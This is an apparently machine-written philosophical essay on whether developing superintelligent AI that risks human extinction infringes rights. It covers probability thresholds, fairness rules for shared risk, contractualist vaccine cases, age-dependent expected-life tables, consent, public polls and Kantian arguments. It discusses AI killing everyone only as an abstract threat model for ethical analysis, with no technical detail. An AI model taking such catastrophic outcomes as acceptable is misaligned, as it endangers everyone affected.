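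The paralysis problem does not arise at these levels, because a right against a 10% or 1% risk of death would not forbid anyone to cook or drive. Many philosophers who doubt that there is a right against risk doubt it mainly because they fear paralysis. Stockholm University lists Robert Nozick, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Railton among those who raise the problem. Their worry is a good reason to reject a right against every risk, but no reason to reject a right against a risk this large.

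If the risk is one in a million, nobody has a complaint under the High Risk Thesis, but eight billion people do under the Risk Thesis. Each complaint is only as strong as Jones's against the driver. If the complaints combine as McCarthy suggests, they could rule out taking the risk for a slightly better product, though perhaps not for a cure for cancer.

On the normalcy view, whether building an AI infringes people's rights depends on how a disaster would come about, not on how probable it is. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If a company built a superintelligence without one and it killed everyone, the outcome would need little explanation. Extinction would be one of the normal outcomes of building it, so the company would infringe everyone's rights even if the chance of extinction were one in a million. If developers instead had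 a well-understood method of alignment and several independent safeguards, extinction would require several failures that each needed explaining, and building the system would be more like making toast.

Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Someone who agrees will think that extinction would require a lot of explanation. An advantage of the normalcy view is that it makes this a disagreement about how the systems work, which engineers can investigate without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

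A weakness of this test is that the answer depends on how one describes the act. Extinction would be a very abnormal result of "training a slightly larger model" but perhaps a normal result of "building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control", and a company might be doing both at once. Smith recognises that how an act is described can change how its risk is assessed, and expects some cases to be difficult. The fenced river also suggests that normalcy should not be the only test. If AI had many safeguards and still carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, people would have good reason to object, however much explanation the disaster would require. Smith notes that one can also accept a probability threshold, and for AI the combined view seems better than either test alone.

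Both kinds of threshold have a further problem, because developers build AI in many steps. Suppose a company reaches superintelligence through 100,000 small changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. No single change crosses the threshold of one in 500,000, but the total risk is about 9.5%. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole project. When several companies each contribute part of the danger, it is less clear whose project the threshold should apply to.

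### From infringement to violation

Even if a 10% risk infringes everyone's right, developers violate it only if they lack sufficient justification. The man who plays roulette for fun has none, but developers can cite the medical benefits that Bostrom describes.

On McCarthy's theory the good must exceed the burden, probably by a lot. McCarthy also mentions a possible further condition, taken from Thomson, that at least one person must gain more than the holder of the right loses. Consequentialists have no such condition, so they can add up small conveniences to billions of users until the sum outweighs a great many expected deaths. Under the condition, no number of small conveniences could justify imposing a 10% risk of death on anybody, because no single user gains nearly enough. Centuries of extra life could still meet it. The rights argument is therefore much stronger against the commercial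 case for running a large risk than against Bostrom's. To defeat Bostrom's case too, a critic would have to show either that a 10% risk of death belongs with the high doses of radiation, which no benefit is enough to justify, or that people must agree to the risk first.

People also differ in how averse they are to risking their lives. The project at Stockholm University starts from the hypothesis that a right against risk is stronger for someone who is more averse to the risk, and it criticizes McCarthy for giving equal weight to equal expected harms. If the hypothesis is right, a sick 80-year-old who is eager to take the risk may have a weaker claim against it than a young parent who dreads it. Developers can't expose one without exposing the other, so they would owe the parent a justification, and the 80-year-old's enthusiasm would not be enough.

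### When everyone dies together

The million people in the river case face separate risks. One may fall ill while the next does not, so the chance that at least one comes to harm is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Extinction is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that anyone dies is also one in a million. The expected number of deaths among a million people is one in both cases. But unlike the landowner, the developer can truthfully say that almost certainly nobody will get hurt.

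This undercuts one reason for condemning the landowner, which was that somebody would probably come to harm. It also removes a difficulty for the High Risk Thesis, because when the group and each member face the same risk, a large risk to the group is also a large risk to each member. The difficulty returns for disasters that kill only some people. If AI had a 1% chance of killing a random tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be one in a thousand, which falls below a threshold of one in five hundred.

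None of this weakens any one person's complaint. A woman who lives by the river has a one in a million chance of dying whether or not her neighbours would die with her, and her right concerns what others do to *her*. If they would all die together, she stands to lose her family and friends as well. The same number of people have a complaint either way. So if the river is worse than the pond because more people have a claim against the landowner, as McCarthy holds, a shared risk of the same size is just as serious. Anyone who still prefers the shared risk must be relying on a view about which outcomes are worse.

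In one respect the shared risk is harder to justify, because nobody can insure against it. McCarthy distinguishes two ways to compensate people for a risk. Whoever imposes the risk can promise to pay in full only if the harm occurs, or can pay everyone at the outset for bearing the risk. The promise is usually better, because it requires far fewer payments and nobody needs to know the probability of harm. If a driver is sure to pay for any damage, other people are no worse off for having faced the risk.

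Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, so developers would have to pay in advance. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk to everyone would cost them $80 billion, which the largest companies might be able to pay, and a 1% risk would cost $800 trillion. Many believers in rights would refuse to put a price on a life, but these sums suggest that developers cannot rely on compensation to make an infringement of this size acceptable.

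### The charge of hypocrisy

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that people who believe in moral rules can hardly oppose AI on these grounds without hypocrisy, since they drive to work although they may run somebody over and talk to people although they may pass on the flu. Decker concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, and adds that anyone who argues about the numbers has conceded the case to consequentialism.

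The charge of hypocrisy is fair against someone who holds that nobody may ever impose any risk. It does not apply to the theories discussed here, which all explain why driving is permissible. If a toaster has about a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, a 10% chance is at least a hundred million times greater. A person can accept the first risk and object to the second without hypocrisy.

The flu is a harder example, at least for Smith. Someone catching it from a conversation needs no special explanation, and if that person is old and frail, their death from it may not need much explanation either. Smith could answer that a person who knows he has the flu should stay away from the frail. That seems right, but it means the normalcy view condemns some fairly ordinary behaviour.

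Decker's point about numbers is mistaken. A speed limit is a number, but a driver who breaks it is not excused by showing that the passengers benefited more than the pedestrians suffered. Probability in the High Risk Thesis likewise determines whether someone has a claim at all, without making that claim one more item in a sum. Decker's point is stronger against McCarthy's version, which is closer to weighing, since the debate there is about how much good is enough. Even so, requiring the good to outweigh the burden by a wide margin, perhaps for some individual and not only in total, is a different rule from maximising the total.

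Decker also plays down extinction itself, on the ground that everyone alive will die anyway and extinction only changes when they die. But every murder victim was going to die anyway, and that is no defence to murder. It is hard to see why it would be a better defence with eight billion victims. People's mortality does affect how many years they stand to lose and how much a cure for ageing would be worth to them, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to choose the time of their death.

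### If only actual harm infringes rights

Someone could avoid most of these puzzles by holding that people have a right only against actual harm, not against risk. On this view, frontier developers have not infringed anyone's right by creating a danger of extinction. They will have infringed the rights of about eight billion people if AI kills everyone, but nobody's if it turns out well, however recklessly they behaved.

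The sleeper case is the main objection to this view. In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen examines a range of similar cases, in which one person seems to violate another's right against harm without harming them, and argues that they are a serious problem for most theories of rights. The problem is worst for theories on which every right protects its holder's well-being, since the holder's well-being is unaffected in these cases. McCarthy thinks a separate right against actual harm is unnecessary, because someone who knowingly harms another imposes a risk with a probability of one, which a right against risk already covers.

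The choice between the two rights affects how a right to life can be used. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of AI, starts from the human right to life because people who lose their lives lose every other right too. If that right forbids only killing, nobody can say whether a company has respected it until the outcome is known. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights largely protect people against having risks imposed on them, and that rights understood this way can guide policy in advance.

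Defenders of the narrower right can still call reckless development gravely wrong and want the law to forbid it. Anyone with a strong duty not to kill has a reason to avoid acts that may well kill, and a 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of infringing eight billion rights. But these defenders cannot say that developers are already wronging people alive today by endangering them, so they cannot say that the danger gives any of those people a claim to have the work stopped.

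People who make this case also have to decide how to compare chances of infringing rights. If they aim only to minimise the chance of infringing any right, they should prefer a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction to a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing a single neighbour. That is absurd, since the first risk carries 8,000 expected deaths and the second 0.001. They can avoid this conclusion by counting how many rights each disaster would infringe, as well as how likely it is.

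## The case that a shared risk is permissible if it is fair to each person

Anyone who believes in a right against risk has to say when that right can be overridden. McCarthy allows this when an act does enough good compared with the burden it imposes, no matter who benefits. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the people put at risk should themselves benefit from an arrangement that treats them fairly. On his view, developers could justify even a substantial risk if AI's benefits reach the people who bear it.

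### Hansson's five rules

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a simple rule and revises it until it works for ordinary life. The first version permits any risk whose benefits outweigh it. Professional risk analysts usually reason this way, but the rule ignores how risks and benefits are distributed. A polluting factory may bring Sweden enough wealth to outweigh the harm to health, yet its neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive a much smaller share of the wealth. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, contrasts this rule with mainstream economics, which does not endorse taking money from the rich for the poor if the rich object. Under the risk analysts' rule, however, the same rich people may expose a poor woman to danger against her will if they gain enough from it.

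A second rule requires that the risk be outweighed by a benefit to the person who bears it. This would stop nearly all car traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most strangers' driving. So a third rule lets people exchange identical risks, and each driver accepts the risk from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. But people also exchange different risks. A woman may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while the people who use it live beside a factory that supplies her. The fourth rule therefore requires only that a risk belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

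Hansson finds that this rule also permits injustice, because a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. In his example, one class is protected while the other does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Under his final rule, nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it belongs to an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A developer would have to explain why this particular woman may be put in danger, not just show that the risk is worthwhile on the whole.

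Taking fairness this seriously can lead to more deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still release it to avoid being unfair to the repairman. Many people would send him in, or at least ask him to go.

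### Risks that people exchange

The legal scholar George Fletcher uses a similar idea of exchange to decide when an injured person can claim damages. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argues that victims have this right when they are injured by a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater than any they imposed in return and different in kind. Two pilots flying near each other create the same danger for each other, so neither owes the other damages for a collision unless one was negligent. A homeowner poses no danger to aircraft, so if a plane falls on her house, the plane's owner must pay even if the pilot flew carefully. Fletcher's underlying principle is that everyone has a right to the most security compatible with the same security for everyone else.

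People at risk from AI impose nothing comparable on its developers. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone else over the race towards superintelligence, and therefore over whether Häggström lives to 65. Häggström has no similar influence over Amodei's survival. Even if developers would die in the catastrophe too, the risk would not be reciprocal. A pilot who crashes into a house may also die, but the people in the house did nothing to endanger the pilot. The AI companies do endanger one another, like pilots sharing the same airspace, so they have little ground for complaint among themselves, but everyone else is in the position of the people in the house.

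Fletcher excuses people who could not have known of a danger or who acted under compulsion, such as a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. He observes that these excuses seldom help people who blast rock or dust crops, because they typically choose the work and know its risks. The same is largely true of the developers who signed the extinction warning.

Still, a nonreciprocal risk is not automatically wrongful. Fletcher accepts that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, and he does not think a victim's right to damages includes a right to stop the activity. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He thinks two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first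 counts against developers because they could decline to build, whereas the public cannot move out of reach of a superintelligence. Developers may have a stronger case on the second if they can show that the public benefits.

### A million children and three vaccines

Contractualism offers another test of whether an arrangement is fair to each person. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made famous, people may reject a principle only on their own behalf and may not add their complaints together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob has a much stronger complaint than any one of them, so killing him is wrong however many people would feel better.

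The strength of a complaint is less clear when the harm may never happen. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines in detail a test case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a separate 0.1% chance of dying |
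| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 children whom the doctors can already identify die |

Frick favours the second vaccine. He judges a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives her 8, and the second gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the second, as would a guardian of any other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the 1,000 families whose children the third vaccine will certainly not protect.

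Other contractualists judge a risk *ex post*, by how people can be expected to fare afterwards. The second vaccine will almost certainly fail some children, who will die. Death grounds a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, so these contractualists would choose the first vaccine, even though nobody knows which children the second would fail. Their view is very restrictive. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be hurt, and their complaints are stronger than that of any traveller who has to give up flying. The ex post view therefore seems to require society to ground the planes. Endörfer thinks requiring compensation for the victims makes the view less restrictive.

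Rüger rejects Frick's view because it can mean sacrificing one person to spare others a much smaller harm. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the thick boxes, permanently disfiguring the other 25. If Zeta is visible in the ordinary box, contractualists agree on saving her. If the boxes are opaque and a disfigured person's life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.52 if the villain shoots at the thick boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary one. On Frick's view, we should then let the person in the ordinary box die, merely because nobody knows who it is.

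### When everyone lives or dies together

Suppose launching an AI system carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. Before the launch, each person's complaint is a tenth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Each complaint would be equally strong if eight billion people each faced a separate 10% risk, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike.

The ex post view does not. With separate risks, about 800 million people would die, so somebody would almost certainly have a full-strength complaint. With a shared fate, there is a 90% chance that nobody would. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and suggests that ex post contractualists may discount less likely harms by their probability. Rüger also thinks they should consider how likely deaths are. If they do, each person's complaint is again worth a tenth of a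 death, and the two views agree.

This is awkward for the ex post view, which is usually the stricter view. It seems to forbid air travel because debris will injure about ten people in ten million. If the planes instead carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person on the ground would face the same probability of a worse harm. Yet the ex post view would then give each person almost no complaint, because most probably nobody would be hurt.

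Zameska appears to adopt a stricter reading, on which ex post contractualists count an outcome in full however unlikely it is. Everyone would then have a complaint of death against any launch that could cause extinction. But a patient whom AI might have cured would have the same complaint against not launching. The stricter reading therefore gives no clear verdict and no way to distinguish a reckless launch from a careful one.

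The two views may also agree against developers, because contractualists judge general principles as well as single acts. If society let any company launch a system with a 10% risk of extinction, many companies might do so. After 30 launches with independent risks, the chance that one of them killed everyone would be about 96%. On either view, each person's complaint against the principle would then be nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death. Developers could answer that the risks are not independent, because the first superintelligence to share human goals might protect people from later ones. If they are right, the complaint would be closer to a tenth as strong as one against certain death.

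*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts a person's complaint when harm to them is a matter of objective chance, but not when people merely don't know whether it will happen. On this view, the person in the weak box has a full complaint, because who that person is has already been settled and is only unknown. The proposal is hard to apply to AI, because whether a particular design would kill everyone may also be settled already, and the 10% may reflect only what engineers don't know. Everyone would then have either a full complaint or none, and nobody could tell which.

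### A good bargain for the old and a bad one for the young

Frick's argument for the second vaccine works because all the children face the same odds and have the same amount to lose. People facing AI differ in how much life they have left. Suppose that success adds 20 years to everyone's life and failure kills everyone immediately. If *x* is the risk of failure, a person with *L* years left gains in expectation when

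(1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*,

which holds when *x* is below 20/(*L* + 20).

| Years left without AI | Gains if the risk is below | Expected change at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | +12.5 years |
| 20 | 50% | +8 years |
| 40 | 33% | +2 years |
| 60 | 25% | −4 years |
| 80 | 20% | −10 years |

At a 30% risk, someone with 40 years left, the average Bostrom uses, gains two expected years of life from the launch. A young adult with 60 years left loses four, and a baby with 80 years left loses ten. Hansson's rule would forbid the launch, since it requires the system to work to the advantage of each person. In this example, the limit is a 20% risk, because anything higher would leave the people with the most life ahead of them worse off.

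Ex ante contractualists compare the strongest complaint on each side, so the losers have no veto. If they measure complaints in expected years of life, the baby loses ten years from a launch, and the person with five years left loses 12.5 if there is no launch. They should therefore favour launching until the risk reaches 32%. They might think that a complaint against being put in danger counts for more than one against not being helped. If it counts double, the limit falls to about 27%.

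Much larger medical gains would remove most of this conflict. If success gave everyone the 1,400 years in Bostrom's simplest model, even the baby would gain at any risk below 94%. But that calculation compares launching only with never launching, and developers can also launch later.

Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, and success still adds 20 years. Someone with 60 years left can expect 72 more years if the AI is launched now. If she is sure to survive the wait, she can expect 10 + 0.99 × 70, or about 79 years, if it is launched later. Someone with only five years left can expect 22.5 years from a launch now, but would die before the later one. So once waiting is possible, even a launch with a 10% risk is not in everyone's interest, although everyone in the table would prefer it to having no AI at all.

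Comparing complaints has a strange result here. The dying person loses 17.5 expected years by waiting, more than the roughly seven the younger one loses by not waiting. Since complaints are not summed across people, a single dying patient would have a stronger complaint than any of the billions of young people whom an early launch would endanger, and could apparently insist on launching early.

Frick faces a similar problem in the case of Jones, a trapped miner. Rescuing Jones would use up money that could otherwise cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, who faces certain death, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save 20, and Frick concedes that his view goes too far in that case. He would add a principle about people's well-being in general. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth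 much by itself if its defenders add other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. Contractualists who want to stop one patient from deciding for billions may still have to add such a principle, which would bring their view closer to weighing total benefits and harms than they would like.

They could also question whether AI resembles the vaccines. The virus will soon kill every child if the doctors do nothing, while a young adult with 60 years left faces no such emergency. The developers would also create a new danger for her, whereas the vaccines only fail to remove an existing one. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery suits the dying patient, but it describes the young adult's situation poorly.

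### Who gets the benefits, and who sets the terms

The age table assumes that success gives everyone 20 more years. People who get nothing from AI lose at any risk above zero. At a 10% risk, someone with *L* years left breaks even if success gives her *L*/9 extra years. With five years left she needs about seven months, and with 60 years left she needs nearly seven years, or something else that she values as much. Gains to other people, such as an extra century of life for a billionaire, don't make the risk fair to her.

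Developers can reasonably argue that it could reach her. Medical knowledge is easy to copy, and a new vaccine or a cure for a common disease can help people who never use AI. Poor people, who die younger, may have the most to gain. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that everyone very likely has a claim to benefit materially from AI, directly or through states and other intermediaries, though some people may be owed more than others. An exclusive right to a technology obliges everyone else to respect it, and the paper points out that it is hard to explain how one inventor's act could bind them all. Governments could meet everyone's claim by putting a stake in AI companies into a public fund that pays for health care worldwide or sends each person a dividend.

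Developers could also describe AI as part of a larger system of technological progress that has lengthened most people's lives. People put up with the dangers of new inventions and enjoy the benefits of old ones, much as the neighbours of Hansson's two factories do. But an exchange like this needs time for gains and losses to even out, and extinction would end it. Hansson argues that if compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. He denies that a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life could be evened out in this way.

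A person can also have a claim to benefit without actually benefiting. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in the mid-1990s, but over the following decade millions of people in Africa died without them. No current arrangement guarantees a share of AI's gains to everyone it endangers. If a poor woman gained a few years of life while investors gained centuries, she would be better off, but Hansson's example of the two classes suggests that she could still call the system unfair.

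Developers also largely decide how fast to go and how much risk to accept. Road users are subject to speed limits, driving tests and courts, and in a democracy they can vote to change the rules. Most of the people AI endangers have no vote in the United States or Britain, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their headquarters. Hansson thinks experts should investigate the facts and options but not make the decisions, because choices about risk involve social values and bargaining, and experts make mistakes. Someone who doubts the engineers' estimate of 10% has a reason to want a say, even if the bargain would be good for her if that estimate were correct.

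Some people want no part in AI at all. Contractualists do not treat a personal dislike of technology as decisive, because they consider the reasons that people in a given position normally have. But they must consider the position of someone who bears a risk and will never use the technology that creates it. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to debris from a kind of plane he would never board.

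The fairness test is probably not so strict that it would forbid air travel along with AI, even in Jeb's case, because the risk to him from aircraft is so small. Even if the debris killed people instead of injuring them, a one-in-a-million risk would shorten the life expectancy of someone with 60 years left by about half an hour. Jeb probably gains that much from living in a country with aircraft, if only because they sometimes carry medicines. A 10% risk would shorten his life expectancy by six years, and developers would have to show him how he would gain those years back.

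## Consent, and being treated merely as a means

Even if developers could show Jeb, the Amish farmer, that AI would give him back more years than the risk takes away, he could still object that nobody had asked him. A surgeon who operates on a competent woman against her will wrongs her, even if the operation adds ten years to her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the requirement of consent displaced the older idea that "doctor knows best" during the 20th century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the Nazis' medical experiments, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". If building superintelligence resembles heart surgery, as Bostrom suggests, then everyone is the patient and developers need everyone's consent.

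### The driver who asks

Häggström imagines someone riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Both hope to do something useful at the risk of something far worse. But the driver knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Altman is also risking eight billion lives instead of four, and has asked hardly anyone, whereas the driver asks first. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, so the release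 imposed at most a pure risk. However, Häggström directs the argument at the companies' whole course, not just at one model.

He admits that five minutes is trivial beside the good GPT-5 might do, which limits what we can conclude from the comparison. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death lowers life expectancy by nearly five months, so jumping to save five minutes is a terrible choice whether or not the driver asks. To see what consent adds, imagine that one passenger is having a heart attack and will probably die unless the taxi reaches a hospital quickly. The jump might then save more life than it endangers. The driver should still ask the others and let out anyone who refuses before he jumps, but AI developers can't exempt people who refuse from the risk.

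### A veto for everyone, or a vote

Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that informed consent, which doctors obtain from one patient at a time, does not carry over to engineering projects and other decisions that affect many people together. Häggström takes a dilemma from him. If everyone affected has a veto, no project that affects millions can go ahead, because somebody will always refuse. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But if people have no veto, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

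Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made people richer, so he does not demand informed consent in the medical sense. He still thinks companies need the public's agreement. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters understand it, and noted that nothing like this exists. He thinks people are entitled to a say even if no catastrophe occurs, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

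In his 2026 essay, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He also complains that Bostrom's paper on when to launch it never mentions consent, an omission he thinks "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset".

Bostrom could answer that he was working out what would be good for people, not who may decide. The complaint still has some force, because his models use life expectancy in place of people's own judgement. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and that few would accept even 1%. Launching the AI on the ground that these people are confused about what they really want would be paternalism. It would also endanger everyone, whereas a doctor who overrules one confused patient does not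 endanger the others.

### Whether a majority can waive a minority's rights

Each person can waive their own rights, but not anyone else's. If two passengers want to jump the bridge and the third does not, she has been outvoted but has not consented. If two-thirds of the world's people accepted a 10% risk of extinction, about 2.7 billion people would not have accepted it. About a quarter of humanity is under 15 and too young to give valid consent. Parents can decide for their children, but normally only for the children's own good.

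Defenders of a vote can point out that majorities already put minorities in danger. Elected governments license nuclear power stations, raise speed limits and go to war, and few people think every opponent should have a veto. A vote on superintelligence would even be fairer than many of these decisions, because the majority would run the same risk it imposed on everyone else, unlike a town that votes to put a waste dump beside its neighbours.

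But most democracies also protect some rights from majorities, and the right to life is the clearest case. Citizens put up with losing a vote partly because they can usually try to reverse it at the next election, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

So a majority vote would not waive the minority's claims, and a launch would still infringe them. The vote could help *justify* the infringement, because the developers would no longer be deciding alone. How much it helps probably depends on what people hope to gain. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially bad to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit, such as a more intense pleasure, that does not reduce anything bad. The same seems true of a risk of death. A majority that wants a cure for cancer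 has a better case for overriding the minority than one that wants more luxury.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls are the nearest thing to a vote on superintelligence so far, and almost all the useful ones come from the United States. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the communications firm Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. It told them that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The survey and a summary appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute is not neutral, since it also organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public agrees, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor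 call for superintelligence ban* discloses.

Three polls from 2026 asked related questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies advanced AI. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later survey by Bryson Gillette.

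| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never; 34% only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
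| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pausing advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

Answers to broader questions show the same unease. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% said AI is developing too fast (also reported in Bull, 2026) and that eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred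 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development down, not stop it.

The answers also depend heavily on the options. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), one option would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves that they would be safe. This ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. Many respondents seem to approve of any plan that sounds responsible. In the 2025 survey, people's favourite policies included both regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, although governments treat those two industries very differently.

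Consent also has to be informed. In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about the abilities of current AI. Among those who scored high, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low, so ignorance probably does not explain the opposition. However, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the firm lists.

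People who answered these polls were neither giving nor refusing consent. Consent is an act that changes what others may do to the person who gives it. A woman who tells a pollster that she likes boxing has not agreed to a fight. No poll in the table asked whether people would accept a stated probability of death in return for a longer life. In the 2025 survey, 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% called extinction a good reason not to, so many people must have said both.

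Polls can still be evidence against a company's assumption that people would agree if asked. They also suggest what might change people's minds. If developers proved that superhuman AI was safe and controllable, the 34% who set that condition could join those already willing or undecided to make a majority of about two-thirds, though the 30% who said "never" would remain opposed.

Developers might argue instead that people consent to AI by using it. But in the same survey, 46% used AI tools at least weekly and 64% rejected the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, so at least a tenth of respondents did both. Giving up chatbots also would not reduce a person's exposure to extinction. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments on similar grounds. He wrote that a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the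 captain's rule by staying there, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Americans are also only about 4% of the people whose agreement Häggström wants. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third of whom ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, but it measures awareness, concern and trust in regulators rather than consent. Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026, and is still checking whether those who have never used AI can give meaningful answers. If they cannot, a worldwide vote would have the same problem.

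### Endangering people without using them

Kant's formula of humanity tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. It permits people to use one another. A passenger and a taxi driver use each other, one to cross town and the other to earn a living, but both agree to the exchange. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. He uses the lender for a purpose that the lender could not share.

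To treat someone merely as a means, one must therefore use them, and do so without regard for them as a person with purposes of their own. A hostage-taker uses his hostage because his plan depends on having one. AI companies' plans do not depend on Jeb, and would go ahead just as well if he and everyone else who never touches AI lived safely on another planet. The danger to him is a side effect, like smoke from a factory, so developers do not treat him as a means at all, and hence not merely as a means.

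This makes the mere-means test a poor fit for most AI risk, although the other half of Kant's formula may still apply. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) discusses a broadly Kantian proposal by the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti. She asks whether imposing a risk is compatible with treating people as moral agents, who are owed some freedom. She thinks risks wrong people by reducing their options. Death removes every option, so on her account a serious risk of death is a serious loss, even for someone who isn't being used as a means.

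Some people do serve the developers' purposes while being endangered. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving taxis and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The company wanted its cars to gain real-world experience, and the boy's mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". The residents were part of the experiment, because the cars could learn to avoid pedestrians only if there were pedestrians around.

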